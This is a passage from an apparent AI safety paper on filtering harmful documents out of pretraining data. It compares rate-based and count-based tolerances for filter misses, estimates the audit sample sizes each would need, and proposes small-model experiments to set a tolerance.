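These two cases need different kinds of tolerance. Suppose a model stays safe as long as harmful documents make up no more than a given share of its training data. The highest tolerable miss rate is then about that share divided by the prevalence of harmful documents, as with a tolerance for dataset error, and the size of the pool doesn't matter. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a maximum share of 0.01% allows a miss rate of 10%.

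Now suppose the model stays safe only if it reads at most *K* harmful documents. In a pool of *N* documents, the limit becomes

miss rate ≤ *K* / (prevalence × *N*)

With *K* = 100, the limit is again 10% for a million documents. For 500 million documents with the same prevalence, it is 0.02%, because the pool contains 500,000 harmful documents and the filter may miss only 100 of them.

How much people have to read to confirm that the filter meets its tolerance also depends on whether the tolerance limits the rate of misses or their number. To show with 95% confidence that less than 0.01% of the unflagged documents are harmful, they need to read about 30,000 random unflagged documents and find none harmful, however large the pool. To rule out *K* or more misses with the same confidence, they have to read a fixed share of the unflagged documents, 1 − 0.05^(1/*K*), and again find none harmful.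 The table treats almost the whole pool as unflagged.

| Misses to rule out | Share to read | Pool of 1 million | Pool of 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 26% | 260,000 | 130 million |
| 100 or more | 3% | 30,000 | 15 million |
| 1,000 or more | 0.3% | 3,000 | 1.5 million |

At a minute per document, reading 15 million documents would take about 125 years of full-time work. A developer with a strict limit on the count therefore cannot use random checks to confirm that a pool of this size meets it. The developer could instead train only on sources it has reason to trust, which leaves fewer documents to check, or filter more aggressively. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* sends documents with two listed terms to a classifier. Removing all of those documents instead would prevent only the classifier's misses. To catch harmful documents among the 91.58% that were never escalated, the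 filter would have to flag documents with a single listed term or use a longer list, which would also remove more harmless text.

A tolerance set as a rate can also allow too many misses for one kind of harm. If the 100 missed documents in the running example are the only ones about a particular weapon, the model trains on everything the pool contains about that weapon. A developer who uses a rate should therefore set it separately for each subject that the model could learn independently of the others.

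To find an appropriate tolerance, a developer could train several small models, returning a different number of harmful documents to each model's training data, and measure when the unwanted knowledge appears. Varying the size of the dataset as well would show whether the number or the share of harmful documents matters. Such tests are expensive but possible, since all the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* together cost about $476,000. The results may not hold for much larger models, which could need fewer documents to learn the same thing.
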